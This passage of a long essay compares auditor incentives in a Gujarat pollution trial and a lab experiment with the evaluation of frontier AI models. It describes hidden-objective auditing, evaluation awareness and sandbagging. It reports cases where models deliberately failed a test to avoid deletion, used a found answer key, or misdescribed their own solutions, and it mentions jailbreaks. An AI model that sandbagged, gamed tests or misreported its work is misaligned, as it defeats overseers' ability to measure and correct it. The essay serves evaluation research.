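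The improvement does not seem to come from using different auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and comparisons over the two years show that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a reformed plant than at other plants. When the researchers also compared each firm's reports with the back-checks, the estimate was in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive.

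About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and any change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the reduction. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, though they had good reasons to believe the extreme readings were real.

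Hardly any more plants met the legal limits. The reductions seem to have come from the worst polluters, which fits the regulator's pattern of penalties. In its own inspections, it threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than a tenth of cases when a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when the reading was over ten times the limit. An honest audit was therefore a serious threat only to very dirty plants, and accurate reports changed behaviour where the regulator was ready to act on them.

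### Four reforms at once

The trial tested a package of changes, so its results don't isolate the effect of any one part, including making errors visible. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. For instance, if plants had kept choosing their auditors, those known for leniency would still have won business, and back-checks alone would have given auditors only a weak reason to be honest.

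The timing gives some clues. In the first year auditors faced no stated penalty for inaccuracy, yet from the start they reported more pollution at the reformed plants than at the others. The figures for the reformed plants then drifted down, presumably as plants cleaned up, but jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began. The figures for the other plants did not jump. Something else could have caused the difference, but it would have had to happen at the same time and affect only the reformed plants.

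There is also tentative evidence that audit firms reported more accurately at ordinary plants if they had recently had a back-check. The firms had previously had no reason to expect back-checks at these plants, but Duflo and colleagues think they had realised they might be checked there too.

Pay for accuracy probably wasn't enough by itself to make auditors report honestly. By the paper's estimate, measuring properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per plant, while the best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 more than the worst-paid. On those averages, an auditor who cared only about that year's money would have made more by inventing the readings. Auditors may also have wanted further assignments or feared losing their certificates, and some may have preferred honest work once they were paid enough to do it.

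Back-checks strengthen several of the weak terms in the deterrence condition. They reveal errors in days instead of years, and nobody can blame a discrepancy on the boiler or the landlord, because the second reading is compared with a particular auditor's. They also address repeated skimping, where the savings add up but a reputation can be lost only once, because the chance of being caught now grows with each audit. A team in Gujarat may audit 15 plants a year. If it invents its figures at all of them, and each plant has a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, its chance of avoiding every check is about 3.5 per cent.

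The auditors in the trial had reason to be accurate even without public shame, because the people who assigned and paid for their work wanted accurate reports and could tell who had supplied them. After the first year, even the regulator received only aggregated reports on the auditors' accuracy, without the detail it needed to penalise particular plants. The trial therefore supports the idea that auditors respond to being found out, but it is weaker evidence that they respond to a bad public reputation.

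A few auditors in Gujarat did good work even without the reform. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues suggest that these firms survived by using their reputation to protect a select group of clients from the regulator. Clients of better auditors incurred fewer costly penalties, though cleaner plants may also have chosen better auditors. The better auditors appeared to earn more, but the estimates of their pay are imprecise. Reputation evidently had some value in this market, but most auditors gained more from a client's goodwill.

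Duflo and colleagues estimate very tentatively that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors. That would move the problem from the auditors to the people checking them, as Barnett predicted for accreditors.

### A market for repairs, played by students

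The researchers in Gujarat could not switch reputation on and off without changing anything else. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter did so in a laboratory, where 936 students played sellers and customers.

Each customer in their game has a problem that is equally likely to be minor or serious, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap service costs the seller 2 points and fixes only minor problems, while a thorough one costs 6 points and fixes both kinds. A working repair is worth 10 points to the customer. The seller posts a price for each service, the customer decides whether to trade, and the seller then chooses what to provide and what to bill. The students played 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four customers, and earned about €14 each.

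Economists call it undertreatment when a seller cheats by giving the cheap service to a customer who has a serious problem. A seller can also cheat by billing for the thorough service after providing the cheap one. A laboratory that skips the humidity test and charges for the full set of tests does something close to both.

The researchers ran 16 versions of the market, one for each combination of four rules:

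- **Liability:** the seller has to fix the customer's problem.
- **Verifiability:** the customer can see which service the seller provided, and the seller can bill only for that one.
- **Reputation:** customers can recognise sellers they have dealt with before.
- **Competition:** customers see the prices of all four sellers and choose among them.

Half of the versions appear below. "Gains achieved" compares what the players earned by trading with the most they could have earned.

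| Rules in force | Customers who traded | Serious problems undertreated | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Verifiability and reputation | 60% | 38% | 30% |
| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 36% | 46% |
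| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |

Reputation alone made customers more willing to trade and reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 per cent of the cases where it was possible. It did not make sellers more likely to fix serious problems. Customers earned 0.75 points per round on average, but could have earned 1.6 by staying out of the market. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that being able to recognise sellers may have made customers too trusting.

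Reputation seemed to reduce undertreatment more when customers could see what they had received. Undertreatment was 38 per cent with both verifiability and reputation, and 60 per cent with verifiability alone. That difference could be due to chance, because students who play together influence one another, so each group of eight counts as only one observation. With competition added, the difference from verifiability alone is statistically significant. Huck, Lünser and Tyran had earlier found large effects of reputation in a similar market where customers always discovered cheating. Dulleck and Kerschbamer think their own results may differ because cheating in their market could go unnoticed.

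Liability worked far better than anything else, but the rules of the game enforced it perfectly by preventing sellers from leaving a problem unfixed. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to prove to a court that the service was inadequate. That took the women with PIP implants years, and courts reached contradictory judgments. Dulleck and Kerschbamer make the same point about medicine, where a patient may know they are still in pain but be unable to prove it.

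### How far student markets generalise

The experiment was a hard test for reputation. Everybody knew that the game would end after 16 rounds, so a good name was worth very little by the end, and standard theory predicted that reputation alone would make no difference. Without competition, a customer met any one seller about four times, and customers could not tell each other about sellers. An audit firm that expects to be in business for another fifty years has much more to lose from a damaged reputation than these sellers did.

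The students also had it easier than people who rely on a certificate, because a customer with a serious problem who received the cheap service found out at once and knew who was responsible. A seller who always provided the cheap service was exposed only about half the time, since the other half of the customers had minor problems and needed nothing more. Even that is much better feedback than the tenants with the carbon monoxide alarm could expect.

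Professionals may also behave differently from students. Training and pride may make them more honest, or experience may make them better at cheating. The students varied widely. With no rules in force, 27 per cent of the sellers provided the right service in all 16 rounds, although nobody could have identified them if they had cheated. A similar proportion never provided the thorough service. The mixture in a real trade will depend on whom it attracts and who can stay in business.

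The typical kind of cheating can also differ between the laboratory and the field. The students mostly did too little, whereas people usually complain that doctors do too much. Dulleck and Kerschbamer attribute this to fixed medical fees, uncertain diagnoses and insurance that pays the bill. The share of serious problems left unfixed in the Innsbruck laboratory, 53 per cent, is therefore not a good estimate of how many inspectors will skimp. The comparison between rules is more useful, and the Gujarat trial, with professional auditors and real factories, fits the finding that inspectors cut corners when poor work is hard to see.

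### Hiding faults in AI models

A back-check needs a second measurement that people can trust. An engineering college can put a probe in the same chimney ten days later, but nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring hidden tendencies in an AI model. A second evaluator can repeat the first one's test and catch mistakes in how the first one ran it, but both will miss any danger the test can't detect.

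A planted fault avoids this problem because the organiser knows the answer in advance. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman that proposes a similar scheme, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. They did not need the scheme in Gujarat, where pollution changed enough by itself.

The first well-known test of this kind for language models was *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, published in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used to train such models, and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three had access to the model's internal parameters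 and its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

This suggests that access matters a lot, but the experiment had only four teams and one model. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19 to 99 per cent, and the fourth team may have been unlucky. A later game by Taylor and colleagues also suggests that access matters. Evaluators who could only exchange messages with the models could not pick out the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

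Human teams are expensive and can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench replaces them with an AI investigator, so researchers can repeat the test many times. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a publicly released Meta model, and gave each version one of 14 odd or worrying behaviours. One subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to users who say they are researchers at Anthropic. The researchers also trained all 56 versions to be less likely to disclose their behaviour.

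The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each altered model for a limited time and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right, and they ran 16 investigations for each combination of altered model and tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
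| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and the results of Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation and more control over the text that the model continues | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same control, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Conversation and a method that alters the model's internal workings to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Access to the model's internal workings helped much less than one would expect from the 2025 game. On the models that were easiest to audit, five tools that read or altered those workings raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools lowered it by about 4 percentage points. The investigator's poor use of the tools was part of the problem. The method meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the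 investigator spent time pursuing those. A more capable investigator might do better with the same access, so these results are weak evidence that human evaluators don't need it.

Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model had been altered to become more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

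Overall rates also don't show which faults a method misses. Using ordinary conversation, the investigator found the model that was preoccupied with animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but found the model that gave in to mistaken users in only 17. Using Petri's results, it found the first in 37 attempts and the second in 41. A developer that relied on either method alone would get a false sense of safety about one of the two.

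### Planted faults and natural ones

How Sheshadri and colleagues planted the faults greatly affected how often the investigator found them, so a success rate of 58 per cent on planted faults does not mean that evaluators miss 42 per cent of natural ones. Averaged across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22 per cent on the hardest. The best tool reached 87 per cent on the easiest group, and someone who had tested only those models would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points, and most did worse.

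Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Training a model to do one strange thing tends to leave a compact, recognisable trace inside it, whereas a tendency that develops throughout training may be spread more thinly. The investigator also knew there was something to find, but an evaluator examining a real model does not know this and must decide when to stop looking.

But a natural fault may also be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to hide it. Several of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, showed up in ordinary replies despite the training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their groups best resembles future frontier models, and they recommend trying each auditing tool on many kinds of altered model.

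Organisers can plant only the faults they think of. Before 2005, few outsiders would have thought to plant a backdated share option in a test of auditors. The 14 behaviours in AuditBench are also all tendencies. Finding them takes a different skill from working out whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, so a good score on AuditBench would not support an evaluator's claim that a model lacks that ability.

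Another gap is that the scoring measures how often an investigator misses a fault but hardly measures false alarms. All 56 models had a planted fault, and the investigator was not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. An evaluator that reported ten problems with every model might score very well and be useless in practice. Adding some unaltered models and penalising false accusations would help, although even unaltered models would have oddities of their own. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove Llama's existing quirks, so their investigator may have found problems that nobody had planted.

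### Who gets to see the score

AuditBench compares tools used by the same AI investigator. A developer can use the results to decide what kind of audit to request. The results do not show whether METR or Apollo Research would have found the planted behaviours, so neither can gain or lose any work because of them. A score can make evaluators more careful only if it identifies the evaluator and reaches somebody who can act on it.

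Publishing the names is the obvious way to do this. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a private score can also work if it goes to whoever assigns and pays the auditors. In frontier AI, the developer usually does both, so a private score is less reassuring. A developer that wanted the truth would hire the evaluator with the best score, but one that wanted a quick clearance would use the scores to avoid the most accurate evaluators. If the scores were public, people who rely on the evaluator's report would at least see that the developer had picked one with a poor score.

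A fair score would need many planted faults. Suppose one evaluator finds 50 per cent of planted faults in the long run and another finds 35 per cent, and each examines ten models. The better evaluator has about a 17 per cent chance of finding three or fewer, and the worse one has about a 25 per cent chance of finding five or more. A public ranking based on one such round would quite often put them in the wrong order and penalise the better one.

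The organisers would also have to make new faults for every round and keep them secret. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models publicly, which is useful for improving tools but makes those models unsuitable for a surprise test. Some firms will go as far as using leaked inspection plans to find out which files inspectors will open, as KPMG did. Evaluators who can recognise a test model may also work hard on that one and skimp on the rest. Back-checks avoid this problem, since an auditor in Gujarat could not know which of his ordinary visits someone would repeat.

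## What published AI evaluations allow anyone to check later

Unlike a planted-fault test, an evaluation of a new AI model has no answer key, so readers can learn whether its verdict was right only from later evidence. The evidence they need depends on what the evaluator claimed. A claim about capabilities might be that the model can find flaws in software. A claim about the strength of safeguards might be that the developer's filters keep criminals from using that skill. A claim about alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its makers intend, might be that the model does not deceive its users. The broadest claim is that releasing the model adds little to the risk of a catastrophe, and it usually depends on the other three.

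### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only during tests is a latent hazard, because its fault is present during the test but harms nobody until later. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes such a fault possible. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model can exploit this recognition by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or by acting more honest and cooperative than it would in ordinary use. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, OpenAI's model o3 took a chemistry test that contained a hidden note about plans to delete high-scoring models. It worked out the right answers but submitted enough wrong ones to fail, although nobody had told it to protect itself.

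Recognising a test can also inflate a model's score. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving BrowseComp, a test of web research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which test it was taking from the unusual form of the questions, then found the answer key and used it.

Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but this source is becoming less reliable. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but it wrote that it might be in a test in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Counting only these written mentions would have wrongly suggested that test recognition was declining. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's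 acknowledgement that the model can often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Anthropic has also looked for signs of test recognition in a model's internal activity. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, it found them on about 26 per cent of the problems in a well-known coding test, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations.

A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines an evaluation only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is experimental evidence that it can. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such reasoning.

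Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example of how this can make a test result misleading. A developer has promised to keep a model's rate of scheming below 10 per cent, and the model schemes in 5 per cent of tests. If it suppresses its scheming by 20 percentage points when it recognises a test, its true rate in use is 25 per cent, so it passes the test despite exceeding the promised limit. Running the test more often doesn't help. Over an equal mix of tests and use, a model that always behaves well in tests and never in use has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both, so an evaluator can tell them apart only by comparing the two settings.

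Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, made such a comparison for OpenAI. They tested whether six models heed warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, the opposite of what most people fear, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Wrong guesses about the test's purpose seem to have misled the models. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of the attempts in which they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8 per cent of those in which they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. In a further experiment, telling the models that they were in a test made no significant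 difference, but giving them the right or wrong purpose for it moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample. But if the result holds up, evaluators cannot correct for models' awareness of being tested by assuming that models always look better in tests.

Hsu and Arnesen could make the comparison because OpenAI keeps anonymised records of how people use its models. An external evaluator usually has no such records, and for an unreleased model hardly any may exist. The developer is therefore best placed to discover that an alignment verdict was wrong. It may also be the party most embarrassed by the discovery, though OpenAI did publish Hsu and Arnesen's comparison.

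### Weak tests and rare triggers

A model can also look safe because the evaluator failed to bring out what it can do, which researchers call under-elicitation. The evaluator may have written poor instructions, given the model the wrong tools or run out of money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes an evaluation company, EquiStamp, whose client wanted a harder test of hacking skill that used serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

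Under-elicitation makes it much riskier to claim that a model cannot do something than to claim that it can. One convincing demonstration establishes an ability, unless the model cheated. But someone with better tools or more patience may later disprove a claim of inability, and many people will try after the model is released.

Another problem is that evaluations can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations. An evaluator who holds 10,000 conversations with it has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at all. If the public then holds 10 million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. Users will soon notice if the model threatens them, but they may never find a subtle weakness that it adds to a computer program.

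OpenAI describes a hazard of this second kind in the system card for GPT-6.2, the safety document it published with two models in November 2026. A model that helps with AI research could alter test results or introduce flaws into research software. Such contributions "may look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm" (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), but they could weaken the safety measures for later models, in which case the harm would come from a model that the first evaluator had never seen.

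### Harm that would have happened anyway

Someone who wants to grow a dangerous virus can already consult textbooks, search engines and videos, so a model that answers virology questions adds danger only if its user gets further than they would have without it. The added danger is the model's marginal risk, and researchers call the extra help "uplift". Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison with people who do not have the model.

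Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to make that comparison. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with a list of goals but no instructions for reaching them. The tasks together resembled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off, and the other 76 could use the internet but no AI models.

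Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

Without the internet group for comparison, the trial's results would have looked alarming. Four novices completed the sequence with AI help, and 69 per cent of the AI group learned to keep a cell culture alive. But 55 per cent of the internet group also learned to do so, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The models had been chosen for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, where leading models outperform experts, so an evaluator who relied on benchmark scores could easily have expected a much larger effect.

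So few people finished the core sequence that the trial can't establish whether the models helped. Its result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, again with a wide margin of error, and people with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A trial would need roughly 1,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise of that size from 6.6 to 9.2 per cent.

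The researchers finished the laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. The trial is therefore a late check on verdicts about mid-2025 models and an even weaker check on verdicts about their successors.

### Who caused the attack?

Suppose an evaluator clears a model that raises the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack from 1.0 to 1.4 per cent, and such an attack then happens. The chance that it was due to the model is about 29 per cent, because four of every 14 such attacks would not have happened without the model. The evaluator can truthfully say that the attack would probably have happened anyway. A court that requires proof that the model more likely than not caused the attack would agree, because the model would have to more than double the risk for that chance to exceed 50 per cent.

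Evidence about the particular attack could change this estimate. Chat records might show that the attacker never used the model, or that the model corrected the mistake that had ruined his three earlier attempts. They would seldom show whether he would have found the correction elsewhere.

Counting attacks would take far too long to show whether the model had raised the risk. Even with the model available, there is an 87 per cent chance that ten years will pass without an attack. If researchers knew that the annual risk without the model was exactly 1.0 per cent, they would still need more than 4,000 years of records to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 1.4 per cent. Yet if each attack would kill 100,000 people, that rise would cause an average of 400 deaths a year.

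At these odds, if a developer releases a model despite an accurate warning, ten years will probably pass without the predicted harm, and the evaluator will look like an alarmist. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht expected sceptics to make this argument about OpenAI's o1 model, which the company released even though it had worried some evaluators. He would like evaluations to lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to releasing it without limits, so that people can later see who raised a false alarm. That would help people check bold predictions, but it would not help much with a forecast of 1.4 per cent, which a decade without the harm can neither confirm nor refute.

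### From a tester's finding to a release

The record of GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two models OpenAI released in November 2026, makes it possible to follow one outside finding from test to release. The tester was SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. It gives these dates in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
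| 26 October | SecureBio receives access to the model, including versions with some safeguards removed |
| 30 October | SecureBio gives OpenAI its preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated candidates for release |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary |

To guard against biological misuse, OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers watch for dangerous conversations. When SecureBio tested an early version with the classifiers switched off, the model rarely refused a set of requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set.

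Versions with all their safeguards in place had refused throughout. If OpenAI had released the early version, the classifiers would have hidden the missing refusals from ordinary users until somebody got past them. SecureBio found the fault because OpenAI gave it a version that the public cannot use.

SecureBio could also test the repair, unlike the UK AI Security Institute when it evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.5, in April 2026. The institute's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final configuration before the release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Even SecureBio's retest was limited, because it used the same task that had revealed the fault. Testing with new requests would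 give stronger evidence that the model had not merely learned to refuse the old ones.

OpenAI then had to decide whether its protections were good enough. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, the company rated both models "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and "Critical", a higher level, for cybersecurity. It also reported adjusting the models' refusals after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well than before. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

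Suppose somebody uses the model to evade screening, and people die. SecureBio may have left out the kind of request that worked. OpenAI's trainers may have made the refusals too narrow, the team behind the classifiers must have missed something, the managers judged the arrangement safe enough, and the attacker meant to do it. This is diffuse causation, and OpenAI's approach makes it more likely. The company uses several layers of protection so that no single failure leads to harm. That is sensible engineering, but any harm that does occur will have several failures behind it.

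If three independent layers of defence each stop 90 per cent of attacks, one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If an evaluator has wrongly certified one of those layers, and it stops only half, five attacks in 1,000 succeed, and four of those five are due to the weak layer. Yet every successful attack also got past the other two layers, so the evaluator can always blame somebody else. Records of how many attacks each layer stopped would identify the weak one, perhaps before anyone was hurt, but the developer holds those records.

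The external testers of GPT-6.2 Astra also disagreed with one another. thezvi reports that Sequitur Research found large improvements in the model's biological abilities over GPT-6 Astra, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. On cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute placed the model at the frontier, but Irregular's results showed no improvement. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. The testers may also have measured different skills, in which case none of them made a mistake. A reader who sees only the conclusions cannot tell which explanation is correct.

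### What the reports leave out

To judge an evaluator's work later, a reader needs to know what the evaluator did, what access it had, and who paid. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. It scored each report's coverage of nine kinds of information from 0 (none) to 2 (comprehensive).

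| Information in the report | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity: how the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Only seven of the 20 reports had anything on access and resources, and only three, all from developers, had anything on integrity. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute scored zero on integrity. Staufer and colleagues scored what the reports disclosed, not the quality of the work, so a zero does not mean that an evaluator had a conflict of interest. Practice may also have improved since early 2025, and SecureBio's list of dates is encouraging. But a reader of these reports could seldom have told whether an evaluator had missed a danger through carelessness or because it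 had only three days and a slow connection.

Some verdicts rest on facts that the evaluator has seen but is not allowed to publish. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, half-jokingly calls this "evidence-laundering". He gives the example of METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, where readers have to trust a conclusion drawn from the company's secrets. By contrast, he says, an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models were unable to scheme used only evidence that readers could see. Secrecy can be justified, since full details might help a competitor or an attacker, but it leaves the evaluator's peers with nothing to examine.

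Raters who give a company no credit for what it keeps secret can lose credibility with insiders. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers, first gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind knew more about the company's security and found the ratings less credible as a result.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best that current practice achieves and the top two not yet feasible. They recommend the second, which requires more access to private information and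 less reliance on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might do such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal. They probably also know the present weaknesses better than most.

At today's level, an evaluator could clear a dangerous model without being careless if the developer misled it, much as TÜV Rheinland says PIP deceived it. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. An evaluator accused of missing a fault could therefore reply, as TÜV SÜD did about the dam, that the fault was not there on the day of the test. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want every finding to include its assumptions and to lapse when they no longer hold.

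### Testing by invitation

Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting much less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often share one capped connection, so they cannot run large tests in that time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine testing organisations for one developer and reports a longest continuous period of access before a release of two to three weeks. By comparison, the laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks.

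Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because developers give evaluators access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without letting the institute test it first, which it had not done before. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give the institute its next models. OpenAI evidently did not withdraw permanently, since the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra. The US government's tests of models' hacking abilities are also voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

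A developer can leave out a tester for many reasons, including haste and secrecy. But an evaluator that wants access to the next model has to consider how the developer will react to its report on this one, so a strict evaluator can lose work, as a strict auditor can.

Deeper access would help more with some verdicts than with others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit, varying the auditor's access to the model, the number of questions allowed and the computing capacity. More questions and computing mattered more than access for testing whether a model treated two groups of people differently. Access to the model's inner workings was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off a false answer as the model's own. In detecting lies by language models, a little inside access helped a lot, but more did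 not always help when the lies were of an unfamiliar kind. The first two simulations used small, simple models, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems. The findings still suggest that an evaluator who can only ask questions can check some claims reasonably well and others poorly, and should not earn the same trust for both.

### What users find out after a release

Evaluators of released models nevertheless get some feedback far sooner than dam inspectors do. In one case, peers publicly identified a possible fault in a model and corrected an overstatement about it within days. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a couple of days' testing in November 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. In one task designed to tempt the model to cheat, it took the forbidden shortcut 34 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent when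 an added sentence said the task was a test of behaviour. On a wider set of tasks, the model at first seemed almost perfectly honest, and the cheating flagged by the automatic grader looked like grader error. peralice then read the answers closely and found that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and changed the post's title after a reader objected to it.

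Some organisations do this systematically. The safety company Gray Swan publishes a tracker that compares models on 17 tests, and says it pays for the work itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of one group of tests and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. An evaluator that had vouched for Gemini 3.8 Flash's honesty on such tasks would need to explain that result. OpenAI also offers rewards to people who find universal jailbreaks of its biological safeguards. Such rewards address Arbel's worry that nobody pays for news about reputation, though the developer presumably hears it first.

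Errors are also easier to trace because evaluators are few and sign their reports. If SecureBio claimed that a model could not do something and a student showed that it could, people in the field would know within a day that SecureBio had been wrong. Evaluators with a sense of mission may care more about such an error than a commercial certifier would, and some depend little on developers. Buck says that losing official relationships with AI companies would be a nuisance for Redwood Research but would not threaten its existence. Leicht points out that much of the money for evaluators comes from funders concerned with AI safety, who have no reason to reward a lenient verdict.

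Together, these pressures impose real reputational discipline, which for many capability claims may be stronger than anything auditors face. But the public can check only the version it receives. It cannot repeat SecureBio's test of a model without classifiers, or any test of a model that the developer withholds. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it wanted more time to meet its safety standards. If an evaluator had exaggerated that model's dangers, no user would have discovered it. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, says a misaligned model could also do harm during training or internal tests, before users can examine it.

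Outsiders cannot always rerun the original test, even on a released model. METR and the UK AI Security Institute keep some details of their dangerous-capability tests private. Publishing the questions would make checking easier, but developers could then train their models on them, and a good score would mean less. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues for a middle course in which more reviewers see the details of tests for chemical and biological dangers.

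Evaluation awareness also affects retests. Gray Swan recorded cheating by Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent of its tests, while peralice found an average of about 10 per cent on a different set of tests. Both figures may be correct, but neither measures how the model behaves when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

### Which verdicts get checked

The table gives rough judgements, since nobody has measured how often each kind of verdict turns out to be wrong.

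| Verdict | Who can check it | How soon | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do something dangerous | Other evaluators, and users if safeguards allow | Days or weeks | False alarms about models that nobody releases |
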